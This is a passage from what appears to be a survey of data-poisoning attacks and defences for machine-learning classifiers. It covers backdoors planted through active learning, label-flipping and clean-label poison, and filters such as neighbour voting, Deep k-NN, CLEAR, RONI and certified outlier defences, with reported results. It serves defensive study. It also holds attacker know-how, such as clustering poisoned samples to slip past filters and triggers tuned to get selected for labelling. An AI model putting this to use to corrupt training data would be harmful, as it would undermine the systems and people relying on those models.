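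Without an attack, the mixed strategy loses some of the advantage of uncertainty sampling, though Miller and colleagues considered the loss insignificant. It also requires much more computation. To calculate the expected utility of 190 samples with two possible labels each, the learner has to retrain the classifier 380 times before choosing one sample. This is manageable for a small SVM but not for a large neural network with a pool of a million images. Mixing in random choices instead adds almost no computation.

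The comparison also favours expected utility because the attacker deliberately chose the points with the lowest expected utility, which this strategy would select last. An adaptive attacker could look for points that score well on both measures but still do damage. Random selection is harder to exploit because a point's position does not affect its chance of being chosen, so the attacker can only increase the share of poison selected by adding more of it.

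### Attacks on deep networks

Later attacks used active learning to plant backdoors. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) gives the example of a system that screens image advertisements. An attacker uploads harmless advertisements containing a faint trigger that makes the classifier uncertain. Human reviewers correctly label them as acceptable, and after retraining, the classifier associates the trigger with acceptable content. The attacker can then add the trigger to prohibited advertisements.

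The attacker trained a second neural network to create a trigger pattern that was faint and made the classifier uncertain about images containing it. The attacker did not need to see inside the classifier but could send it up to about 520,000 queries. The classifier returned its probabilities in one version of the attack and only a label in the other, where the attacker took a wrong label as a sign of uncertainty. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, both versions succeeded more than 90% of the time, with poisoned images making up less than 0.1% of the training data. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

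Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tested the attack on their own model in Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that sends uncertain samples to paid workers. All the poisoned images passed its default selection rule. Three workers labelled each of 1,000 images, 210 of them poisoned. The poisoned images received the label the attacker wanted 98.1% of the time, and the remaining answers were "unsure". Clean images received the correct label 99.1% of the time. Adding more workers would not have helped, because the labels the attacker wanted were also the correct ones.

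Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, measured how much the selection rule matters. Their attacker has full access to the model and starts with images of the target class for which the model's predictions are already uncertain. The attacker makes many copies of each image with slightly different noise, blur or brightness. It then adds the trigger to every copy and keeps the one with the highest entropy, repeating this process up to 15 times. In the following test on small colour photographs, the trigger was a faint wave pattern, the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the pool, and the learner labelled 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds.

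| Selection rule | Poisoned images selected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin sampling | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy sampling | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Entropy sampling selected 89.4% of the poisoned images in the first round. Since the poison made up 0.5% of the pool and the round covered 1% of it, about 45 of every 100 images sent for labelling were poisoned, compared with an average of one in 200 under random selection. Margin sampling did better than the other two uncertainty rules, probably because the attacker had optimised for entropy. An image can have high entropy because the model spreads probability over many classes, even if one class is clearly ahead of the second. Across all the experiments, with no more than 1% of the pool poisoned, the attack's success rate reached 94%, though another type of trigger was much less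 effective.

When the attacker designed the images on a different model, the selection rate and success rate fell to about the level of random selection, even if the two models differed only in their random starting values. Keeping the model private would therefore stop this attack, but not one like Double-Cross, which learns from the model's outputs. A defender could make such an attack harder by limiting queries.

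Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising or combining selection rules, but they did not test this. Based on their figures, if three quarters of the first round were chosen at random, uncertainty sampling would choose only 0.25% of the pool, so it could select at most half of the poisoned images. Poisoned images missed in the first round were rarely selected later, because retraining had moved the boundary. However, half could still be enough for a backdoor, since the attack succeeded 30% of the time when margin sampling selected about a third.

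Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried adversarial training on the small colour photographs, which reduced the attack's success rate from over 60% to between 15% and 23%, depending on the strength of the trigger. They also considered discarding unusual samples, but a model needs them to learn about new kinds of data.

### What human review needs

A defender who has people check boundary points should also have them label some random samples. This limits how much of the labelling effort an attacker can take up, and it helps even without an attack. The tutorial *active learning* gives an example in which a learner that always queries the point nearest the boundary settles at an error rate of 5%, although 2.5% is achievable. Even unlimited labels do not help, because the learner never queries the region that would reveal its mistake.

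More than one person should label each boundary point. If three people each mislabel 2% of ordinary images, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. On a hybrid image where everyone is guessing between two classes, the majority is still wrong half the time, but the three will disagree on 75% of such images, compared with about 6% of ordinary ones. Disagreement is therefore a useful reason to leave an image out of the training set, as is an "unsure" answer. With three people labelling each image, the same budget covers a third as many images.

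These figures assume honest labellers. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) reports that a learner that selected samples at random fell to about 50% accuracy when labels were maliciously wrong. Random selection does not prevent labellers from giving false answers. Settles describes methods that estimate each labeller's reliability from repeated labels and send later questions to the more reliable ones. These methods assume that reliability stays constant, so a malicious labeller could answer honestly at first to gain trust.

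Human labellers never see some samples. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested SageMaker, it used the model's own labels for samples on which the model was confident, and trained on those too. An attacker could therefore try to make poisoned samples look certain instead of uncertain. Carlini (2021) showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that this kind of training, in which a model learns from a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones, is vulnerable even when just 0.1% of the dataset is poisoned. The random checks should therefore include samples that the model labelled itself.

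## Checking misclassified points and labels that disagree with their neighbours

Monitoring inputs alone misses false labels on ordinary samples, but comparing labels can reveal them. If someone marks a typical spam email as legitimate, nearly all of its closest neighbours are still labelled "spam". Several filters look for labels that disagree with those of neighbouring samples or with a trained model's prediction. These filters work well against flipped labels, but their main drawback is that some genuine samples also disagree with their neighbours.

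### Relabelling by majority vote

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, started from the observation that an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible will tend to flip labels far from the decision boundary. The neighbours there nearly all have the original label, so the flipped one stands out. Their filter does the following for every training sample:

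1. Find the k nearest other samples, usually by Euclidean distance.
2. Calculate what share of them have the most common label.
3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the sample that label.

The defender can repeat this until no more labels change.

Suppose k = 10 and the filter is checking an email labelled legitimate. Eight of its ten nearest neighbours are spam, so the share is 0.8. The filter relabels the email as spam if η = 0.7 but keeps the label if η = 0.9. With two classes and η = 0.5, the share always reaches the threshold, so every sample takes the majority label of its neighbours.

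Paudice and colleagues tested the filter with η = 0.5 on tumour measurements, spam, and handwritten ones and sevens. Flipping 20% of the training labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on the tumours, 4.5 on the spam and 6.0 on the digits. With the filter, the error on the tumours and spam was about the same as after training on clean data, and the error on the digits was only slightly higher. When there was no attack, the filter made the classifier slightly worse. The training sets had only 100 samples each, and the researchers used another 100 trusted samples to choose k, which is a lot of trusted data for a problem that size.

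The attacker in these tests flipped labels to cause errors, not to evade the filter. An adaptive attacker could place poisoned samples close together so that they become each other's neighbours. For example, seven nearly identical emails, all falsely marked as legitimate, could be placed in a region of genuine spam. With k = 10, each has the other six among its neighbours, so most of its neighbours share its false label. A genuine spam email nearby might have all seven among its neighbours, and at any η up to 0.7 the filter would relabel that email as legitimate. A larger k helps, and Paudice and colleagues found that larger values worked better against heavy poisoning, but they left colluding samples to future work.

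### Rare and hard examples

The same arithmetic can also mislabel small groups of genuine samples. Suppose four real bank notices closely resemble phishing emails. The ten nearest neighbours of each notice are the other three notices and seven phishing emails, so the filter relabels all four as phishing at any η up to 0.7. It cannot distinguish a rare but correctly labelled sample from a mislabelled one, because both disagree with most of their neighbours.

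Paudice and colleagues recognised that the filter changes some correct labels where two classes overlap. They expected these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so have little effect on the classifier. That is plausible if both classes are equally common in the overlap, but if one is rare there, the filter will relabel far more of that class's samples.

This kind of damage can barely change overall accuracy. If a group makes up 2% of the data and its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points. Researchers testing these filters often report losses of about that size and treat them as negligible. Paudice and colleagues reported only overall error, so their results do not show which groups lost accuracy.

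### Clean-label poison around a target

Checking neighbours can also expose clean-label poison, as long as the filter compares features instead of raw inputs. For example, in a feature collision attack on a picture of an aeroplane, an altered frog picture may be closest to other frogs in pixel space but closest to aeroplanes in feature space.

A related attack, the convex polytope, places several poisoned samples around the target so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

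φ(z) = Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ), where every cᵢ ≥ 0 and they add up to 1.

The last layer of a neural network is usually linear, so the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisoned samples' scores. If retraining puts all the poisoned samples on the frog side of the boundary, the target has to end up there too.

In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used a filter that discards a sample if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours, which it finds using features from the layer before the output. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a filter that removes the samples furthest from the centre of their class.

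| Attack | Filter | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision | Distance from centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from centre | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

Each feature collision attack used 50 poisoned images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so losing 0.6% of them means discarding about 300 clean images to remove those 50. In the convex polytope tests, the filter discarded about 21 clean images for every five poisoned ones. Test accuracy was 93.9% with Deep k-NN and 93.4% with the distance filter.

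The defender does not need to choose k precisely. If there are n poisoned samples and k is more than 2n, the poisoned samples cannot form a majority of any sample's neighbours. The defender does not know n, but can set k very high. Peri and colleagues recommend between one and two times the size of the largest class. Accuracy fell sharply once k was more than four times the class size, because the filter was removing too much clean data.

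A large k is dangerous for small classes. Suppose there are ten classes, k is 100, and one class has ten images. Each of those images has at most nine neighbours with its own label. At least 91 neighbours come from the other nine classes, so at least one of those classes supplies 11 or more and outvotes the image's own label. The filter then discards the whole class, even if its images are clearly different from all the others.

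Peri and colleagues found that the filter stopped fewer attacks when the target's class was less than about 70% as large as the others. They copied images in the small classes until all classes were the same size, and the defence again worked almost perfectly. Test accuracy also rose by 8% when the imbalance was severe, though some of that gain may have come from training on balanced classes. Copying does not protect a minority group within a class, because the defender usually has no label that identifies the group.

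These results depend on good features. In both experiments, the network that supplied the features had first trained on clean data. A network that had learned from the poison could place the poisoned images among others with the same label, where the vote would not flag them. The filter also needs the poison to cluster around its target, as Peri and colleagues acknowledge, so it is less useful against gradient matching. An adaptive attacker could choose a target near the boundary, where clean images with the poison's label would add to the votes for keeping the poison.

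### Searching a finished model for pockets

Training on this kind of poison bends the boundary around the target, creating a small pocket of one class inside the region of another. In *CLEAR* (2021), Zhu, Ning and colleagues proposed looking for this pocket instead of the poisoned samples. CLEAR inspects a trained model using a small set of clean images and doesn't need the training data, so it can be used on a model downloaded from an unknown source.

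For each pair of classes, CLEAR takes five clean images from the first class and treats their features as movable anchor points. It then adjusts the anchors by gradient descent to make three things small at once:

- the loss of the anchors when labelled as the first class;
- the loss of their centre when labelled as the second class;
- the distances between the anchors and their centre.

A search succeeds when it finds five points in one class whose centre belongs to another. CLEAR repeats the search from several random starting points and treats the model as poisoned if more than half the searches succeed. The features have to come from a layer with further non-linear processing after it, because in a linear classifier the centre of five points in one class always belongs to that class, so the search could never succeed.

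Zhu and colleagues tested CLEAR on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs. It detected 94% to 100% of poisoned models when only the last layer was trained on the poisoned data, and 87% to 96% when the whole network was trained on it. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it detected 60% to 80% of the models whose whole network was trained on poisoned data. Four detectors designed for backdoors with triggers detected none of the poisoned models, because these attacks do not use triggers.

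CLEAR can also repair a model by retraining it on the centres of the pockets with their correct labels, along with some clean images. On the CIFAR-10 and car models, this retraining stopped most of the attacks with little change in accuracy. It did worst on whole networks poisoned with a single mislabelled image, where 40% of the attacks still worked. Retraining on clean images alone stopped none of those.

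Zhu and colleagues did not report how often CLEAR raises a false alarm on a clean model. This matters because clean networks also have adversarial examples, and a search by gradient descent might find small misclassified regions in them. They argue that an attacker cannot avoid creating a pocket without causing obvious errors elsewhere, but they did not test an attack designed to evade CLEAR. A defender with the training data could turn CLEAR into a filter by looking for suspicious samples near a pocket, but this is also untested.

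### Tight clusters and Beta poisoning

Beta poisoning, an availability attack from 2021, exploits the weakness of small neighbourhoods. The attacker makes each poisoned sample by combining genuine samples from one class:

xₚ = Σ βᵢxᵢ.

The attacker adjusts the weights βᵢ until the result is as typical of that class as possible, then gives it the label of the other class. The poisoned samples all end up near the centre of the class they imitate, so close together that a poisoned sample's nearest neighbours are mostly other poisoned samples with the same false label.

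Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, treated this closeness as a sign of poisoning. They tested four defences on pairs of classes from three image collections, with a poison rate of 20%. Each cell in the table gives the share of poison caught, then the share of flagged samples that were poisoned.

| A sample is suspicious if | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
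|---|---|---|---|
| It is unusually close to its nearest neighbours | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| The majority label changes when the number of neighbours doubles | 100%, 55% | 98%, 62% | 95%, 39% |
| It belongs to the cluster nearest the other class's centre | 100%, 100% | 100%, 95% | 98%, 100% |
| Its distance from the other class's centre is below a threshold | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% |

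The second defence, the only one that compares neighbours' labels, was much less precise. Its results imply that it flagged about 20% of clean digits, 12% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 30% of clean CIFAR-100 images. Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute many of these false alarms to samples near the decision boundary, where the majority label can easily change as the neighbourhood grows.

The check also depends heavily on the number of neighbours. Suppose a tight cluster of 100 poisoned samples lies among genuine samples of the other class. The smaller neighbourhood must contain fewer than about 200 samples, or the genuine ones will already be the majority. It must also contain more than about 100, or the poisoned ones will still be the majority when the neighbourhood doubles. A defender who does not know the size of the cluster can easily choose a number outside this range.

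The near-perfect scores of the other three are probably optimistic. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave each defence its highest accuracy, which requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Using the two defences based on a class centre also requires knowing which class the attacker is imitating. None of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the defences and spread the poison out.

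### Distances in high dimensions

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. If points are random, with independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is about 48% of the average distance when there are two features. With 784 features, the number of pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit, it is about 2%, so a point's nearest neighbours are barely nearer than the rest. The effect is weaker in real images because their pixels are related, and comparing a network's features instead of pixels also helps.

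*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) proposed a filter that does not use distances. It trains a classifier on the poisoned data and sorts the samples by the probability the classifier gives to their labels. It then finds the point where this probability rises fastest, discards the samples below that point, and retrains. Because the threshold comes from the data, the defender does not have to guess the amount of poison. If the classifier trains for too long, it will memorise the false labels and give them high probabilities.

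They compared this with a k-NN filter on seven datasets in which poison made up 10% of the training set. The published error rates divide mistakes by the size of the whole dataset, which makes the share of missed poison look ten times smaller than it was. After correcting for this, the new filter missed about 22% of the poison on average and discarded 1.8% of the clean samples. The k-NN filter missed less of the poison (18%) but discarded more of the clean samples (3.4%).

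Overlap between the classes is a more likely cause of the distance-based filters' errors than high dimensions, which Müller and colleagues blamed. The k-NN filter did worst on spam data with only 57 features, where it missed 51% of the poison and discarded 11% of the clean samples. On four sets of 784-pixel images, it missed between 0% and 23% of the poison and discarded less than 3% of the clean samples. The spam data was also the hardest for the classifier, which reached only 88% accuracy after training on clean data.

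On unpoisoned data, the new filter discarded 1.9% of the samples, and average accuracy fell from 96% to 95%. Müller and colleagues did not break this loss down by group. They expected the filter to do worse when some classes are much smaller than others, for much the same reason as a neighbour vote does. A classifier that has seen few examples of something gives its correct label a low probability.

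### Methods built for honest mistakes

Large datasets contain many wrong labels even without an attacker. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a widely used method for finding them. It starts with cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so no model can memorise the labels it is checking. For each class j, it then calculates a threshold tⱼ, the average probability that the models give to class j for samples with that label. A sample with a different label probably belongs to class j if its probability for j is at least tⱼ. If a sample meets the threshold for several classes, the method picks the most probable one.

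Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cats and 0.6 for dogs, because the models' predictions are usually less confident for dogs. An image labelled "cat" with a 0.65 probability of being a dog looks mislabelled, but an image labelled "dog" with a 0.7 probability of being a cat does not, because 0.7 is below 0.9. A filter that compared each label with the most probable class would have flagged both. Separate thresholds therefore give some protection to classes that are hard to recognise, but not to a hard group within an easy class, because each threshold is an average over the whole class.

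After removing the suspected errors, the method gives more weight to the remaining samples in classes that lost many. If it estimates that 1,000 samples truly belong to a class but keeps only 800, each of those 800 counts 1.25 times in training. Northcutt and colleagues report that cleaning ImageNet this way moderately improved accuracy. Researchers still use the method for ordinary label errors. *Usage frequency and application variety of research methods* (2026), a study of library and information science, used it to clean a dataset before training the final classifier.

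Another method, area under the margin, tracks each sample during training. With several classes, a sample's margin is the score for its label minus the highest score for any other label. The method averages the margin over every pass through the data and treats samples with low averages as suspicious. Early in training, a model mostly learns patterns shared by many samples, so a cat image labelled "dog" tends to get a higher score for "cat" than for "dog". The model memorises the wrong label only later. A correctly labelled but unusual sample can also have a low average, because few other samples support its label.

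Both methods should find many randomly flipped labels, even if an attacker flipped them, but they may be less effective against carefully chosen poison. Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the sample's true class. For example, a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub, but every leopard has the same chance of being mislabelled. An attacker can violate this assumption by choosing which leopards to mislabel.

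Backdoor samples are even harder to detect. Cross-validation spreads them across all parts of the data, so the model that checks one of them has usually trained on others with the same trigger and label, and will predict the attacker's label with high confidence. A model can also learn a simple trigger early in training, which gives the poisoned samples large margins from then on.

### Rejecting samples that lower accuracy

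Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), an early spam-filter method, scores a sample by its effect on accuracy. To test an email, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the mail they already had. They compared SpamBayes's mistakes when trained with and without the new email, averaging over five draws. Using so few training messages makes the effect of a single email easy to see.

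RONI rejected every email from the attack that stuffed spam with legitimate words, and none of the 120 ordinary spam emails in the test. Each attack email caused SpamBayes to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while an ordinary spam email caused at most 4.4 more. Any threshold between these two numbers would have separated the attack emails from the ordinary spam.

RONI failed against a targeted version of the attack, in which the spam contained words from a specific email that the attacker wanted to block, such as a competitor's bid. The damage was limited to that future email, which was not among the test messages, so the attack emails looked no more harmful than ordinary spam.

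Testing samples one at a time also misses poison that works only in combination. In the four-point example under the hinge loss, the attacker needed two copies of (4, 0) to do any damage. RONI would test each copy separately and accept both, because neither does harm alone.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested RONI against StingRay, a targeted attack that discards any poisoned sample whose individual effect is too large. On an Android malware detector, RONI corrected none of the 97 attacks on which it finished running. Even with the advantage of being given the attacker's target input, a version that measured each sample's effect on that input corrected only 15%. On a system that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit, it corrected 40% of the attacks, but the system's F1 score fell by about a third.

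RONI takes more computation as the number of samples grows. SpamBayes mostly counts words, so retraining it thousands of times is feasible. For the image classifier in the StingRay tests, RONI would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for every threshold tried, so the researchers did not run it.

RONI also needs trusted data that represents everything the model will encounter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that and ignore the rest. A small trusted set is likely to lack rare cases, and a genuine sample from a missing group can only seem useless or harmful.

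*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) describes this problem in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. An honest user's data may look nothing like the test set, so a bad RONI score does not prove an attack. RONI with a balanced test set also failed to stop attackers who used many fake accounts.

### Alternatives to discarding

A defender can relabel suspicious samples, as Paudice and colleagues do, which keeps the training set the same size. This works if the label is wrong. If the sample is hard but correctly labelled, relabelling is usually worse than discarding it, because the model trains on a false label instead of missing one example.

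Down-weighting is less drastic than discarding. The defender multiplies a suspicious sample's loss by a number between 0 and 1 to reduce its influence. In the four-point example under the squared loss, the poisoned point at (4, 0) would have moved the boundary only to about x₁ = 0.15 with a weight of 0.1, instead of to x₁ = 2. A genuine hard example would also lose influence, but it would stay in the training set. The attacker can cancel the effect by adding more poison, since ten copies of a point with a weight of 0.1 count as much as one with full weight.

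Human review is the best way to rescue hard examples, and a ranking like the one Müller and colleagues produce lets reviewers start with the most suspicious samples. Reviewers can recognise a real bank notice or an unusual photograph and keep it. However, they cannot identify clean-label poison by checking labels. In the feature collision tests, Deep k-NN flagged roughly 350 images in each attack, and the poisoned ones among them also had correct labels, so putting back every correctly labelled image would restore the attack. If a targeted attack is plausible, the defender should leave out flagged samples even when their labels are correct, and replace any lost rare cases with new examples from a trusted source.

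## Removing outliers before training

An outlier filter discards the training samples that differ most from the rest of the data, rather than comparing labels. The reasoning is that poison closely resembling clean data should have little effect on the model, so an attacker who wants to do damage must use samples that look different. Discarding those samples should therefore protect the model.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested this reasoning in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* by testing five filters against an attacker who knew about them. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. The same filters worked well on some other data.

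### Five outlier scores

All five filters first calculate something from the full training set, including the poison, such as the average of each class. They then score every sample and discard a fixed percentage of each class. In the formulas, x is a sample, y is its label, and μ_y is its class centre, the average of all samples with that label.

- Distance from the class centre, ‖x − μ_y‖. This assumes that clean samples gather around the centre and that harmful ones lie far from it.
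- The slab score, |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)|, familiar from the tests on data streams. This assumes that the line joining the two centres is the direction that matters for classification.
- The loss, ℓ(θ; x, y), where θ stands for the parameters of a model trained on the unfiltered data. This assumes that the model will fit the clean samples better than the poison.
- Distance from a low-rank subspace, ‖x − VVᵀx‖, where the columns of V are the k directions that account for most of the data. This assumes that clean samples lie close to a flat surface with few dimensions and that poison sticks out from it.
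- Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5. This assumes that poisoned samples are isolated.

In the four-point example, the genuine negatives are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the attacker adds (4, 0) with the label −1, either once or twice. The table compares the poison's score with the highest score among the genuine negatives, because the filters rank each class separately. The data set is tiny, so k is 1 for both the subspace and the neighbours.

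| Score | One copy: poison | One copy: genuine | Two copies: poison | Two copies: genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class centre | 4 | 2.24 | 3 | 3.16 |
| Slab | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hinge loss | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from subspace | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 2.24 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With one copy, four of the five scores are higher for the poison than for the genuine negatives. The subspace score is not higher, because the poisoned point lies exactly along the main direction of the data. With two copies, no score is higher for the poison. The copies are each other's nearest neighbours, they have moved the centre of their class from (−2, 0) to (1, 0), and the retrained classifier fits them perfectly. Half of the negative class is now poison, far more than most attackers could manage, but all three effects also occur in real data.

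### Fitting the detector on trusted data

A defender can keep poison from distorting the filter by fitting it on a small set of checked samples. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, proposed the following procedure for classifiers that developers retrain from time to time:

1. Split the trusted samples by class.
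2. Score how unusual each trusted sample is within its class.
3. Set a threshold for each class at a chosen percentile of those scores, such as the 99th.
4. Discard any new sample whose score exceeds the threshold for its label.

The percentile used as the filter's threshold controls the false positive rate. At the 99th percentile, the filter should discard about 1% of clean samples. The defender does not have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

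Paudice and colleagues tested five outlier scores. One of those that needed the least computation was a sample's distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted samples. On a set of emails, poison equal to 20% of the clean data raised a linear classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and filtering by this distance reduced it to 11.6%. On handwritten ones and sevens, the same proportion of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and filtering reduced it to 7.0%. Filtering unpoisoned data raised the error by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

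The trusted set in these experiments was as large as the training set, so the defender could have trained on the trusted samples alone. The attack was also easy to spot because the attacker maximised the damage to the classifier without trying to avoid detection, which pushed the poisoned points far from the genuine ones.

Paudice and colleagues found that emails with randomly flipped labels were harder to remove than the optimised attack's samples. Without a filter, the random flips produced an error of 18.0%, slightly lower than under the optimised attack. With the filter, the error was 14.9%, compared with 11.6% for the optimised attack. Mislabelled emails are still ordinary emails, so they lie closer to the other samples with their label than the optimised samples do. The most damaging attack on an unprotected classifier may therefore be a poor test of a filter.

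### A limit on the worst attack

Testing a filter against known attacks does not show what a cleverer attack could do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated an approximate limit on the damage from any attack. They treated poisoning as a game:

1. The defender collects n clean samples from the true distribution.
2. The attacker, who has seen those samples and knows the defender's method, adds εn poisoned ones.
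3. The defender discards everything outside a permitted region F and trains on the rest. The defender wants the resulting model to have a low test loss, and the attacker wants it to be high.

The attacker's best move is very hard to find directly, because judging any set of poisoned samples requires retraining the model. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore replaced the test loss with a quantity that is easier to calculate. They started by assuming that the test loss is close to the average training loss on the clean samples, which is reasonable if there is plenty of data and the model does not overfit. They then added the loss on the poisoned samples. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total. Finally, they assumed that the filter removes no clean samples that matter, so that the model trains on the whole clean set C plus any poison P inside the permitted region. This gives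 the minimax loss:

M = max over P in F of min over θ of (1/n) · [L(θ; C) + L(θ; P)],

where L is the total loss on a set of samples. The attacker chooses the poison, and then training finds the parameters that fit everything best. If the order is reversed, so that the attacker can respond to a fixed model, the result can only be higher. Against a fixed model, the worst possible poison is εn copies of the permitted point with the highest loss. M is therefore no greater than

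min over θ of [(1/n) · L(θ; C) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Any θ gives a valid limit on M. A filter protects a dataset if some classifier fits the clean data well and has low loss at every point the filter allows.

In the four-point example, suppose the filter knows the true centres, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and permits points within a distance of 1. A classifier with the score x₁ has zero hinge loss on every permitted point, so the limit is zero for any amount of poison. If the permitted distance is 3, the regions for the two classes overlap. An attacker could add (−1, 0) labelled +1 and (1, 0) labelled −1, and the limit would be 0.75. But the best-fitting classifier would still label all four genuine points correctly, because all the loss would fall on the poison. The limit can therefore greatly overstate the damage when the model does not fit the poison.

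### Results with the true class centres

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by basing the filter on the true class centres, which the attacker could not move. The filter combined distance from the centre with the slab score. If an attack succeeds against this ideal filter, a filter that uses estimated centres is unlikely to be safe.

The filter worked well on two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, which a neural network had already converted into features. Even with 30% poison, none of the attacks tested raised an SVM's error above 4%. The calculated limits on the error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. Hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified sample, so a limit on the average hinge loss also limits the error rate.

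A classifier that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative was far more vulnerable. Adding 3% poison raised its error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter knew the true centres. The poison had to consist of whole-number word counts, which made good attacks harder to find. The best attack found did much less damage than the calculated limit, so a better attack might have done more.

These limits assume that filtering removes nothing important. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrated the filters with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which is strict enough to make that assumption doubtful. Calculating the limits also requires the clean data, so a developer can use the calculation to compare filters on known datasets but not to certify a model trained on data from an unknown source. The calculation does not apply to neural networks, because their training may settle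 on poor parameters instead of the best ones.

### Filters that learn from the poison

Real defenders have to estimate the class centres from data that may be poisoned. When Steinhardt and colleagues used estimated centres, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish, compared with about 1% on clean data. The 7% limit no longer applied, because it assumed a permitted region that the attacker could not change.

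The poisoned samples pulled the centre of their class towards them, which rotated the line between the two class centres. The slab filter measures distance along that line, so its permitted region rotated too. The filter then accepted points far outside the original region, including some well beyond the centre of the opposite class. The limit on distance from the centre was too loose to exclude them.

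This takes a lot of poisoned data. With 5% or less, the calculation still certified MNIST-1-7 as safe, because a small group of samples cannot move the average of a large class very far. An attacker with less poisoned data has to find harmful points that the filter already permits.

### An attacker who plans for the filters

In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, the attacker could add up to 3% poison, and each filter discarded 5% of each class. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, but not which of the five filters the defender would use. An attack counted as successful only if it significantly raised the error against every filter. The table gives the highest error that any of their three attacks achieved under this criterion. For the ten-digit data, they reported results for only the centre-distance and loss filters.

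| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 8% |
| All ten digits | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |

On the Enron emails, 1% poison was enough to raise the error to 13%. Other researchers' published attacks all failed against these filters. One of the three new attacks was an improved version of the 2017 method. It raised the error on Enron to 23.7%, but to only 10.0% without the improvement that kept the poison's loss low. A filter's success against the older attacks was therefore weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who expected it.

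Koh and colleagues found that their attacks would have been just as effective if the test had not included the neighbour and subspace filters. Both filters assume that a poisoned sample is unlike the rest of the data, but the rest includes other poisoned samples. Poisoned samples placed close together make each other look normal, and the subspace may shift to include them. Discarding exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because slightly different samples can still be close together.

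Grouping samples in this way also does not reduce the damage an attacker can do. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM or logistic regression where the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex, poison concentrated at one point per class can produce any model that more scattered poison can. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

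The loss filter has a similar weakness. It trains a model on the poisoned data and then looks for samples that the model fits badly, but a successful attack produces a model that fits the poison well. Clean samples that the model misclassifies because of the attack may have higher losses than the poison.

The centre-distance and slab filters were the most useful of the five. They are harder to disturb with 3% poison because the class centres barely move. Without a limit on distance from the centre, an attacker could change the model almost arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the error by another few percentage points. Both filters failed on the text data because the permitted region was too large. The poisoned samples were all within the normal range but still pushed the classifier in a harmful direction.

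A more accurate outlier detector might not fix this. Koh and colleagues point out that even a defender with a perfect model of the clean data cannot always stop an attacker from skewing the data's averages. In a bell-shaped distribution, for example, a sample somewhat above average is ordinary, but adding many such samples would raise the average.

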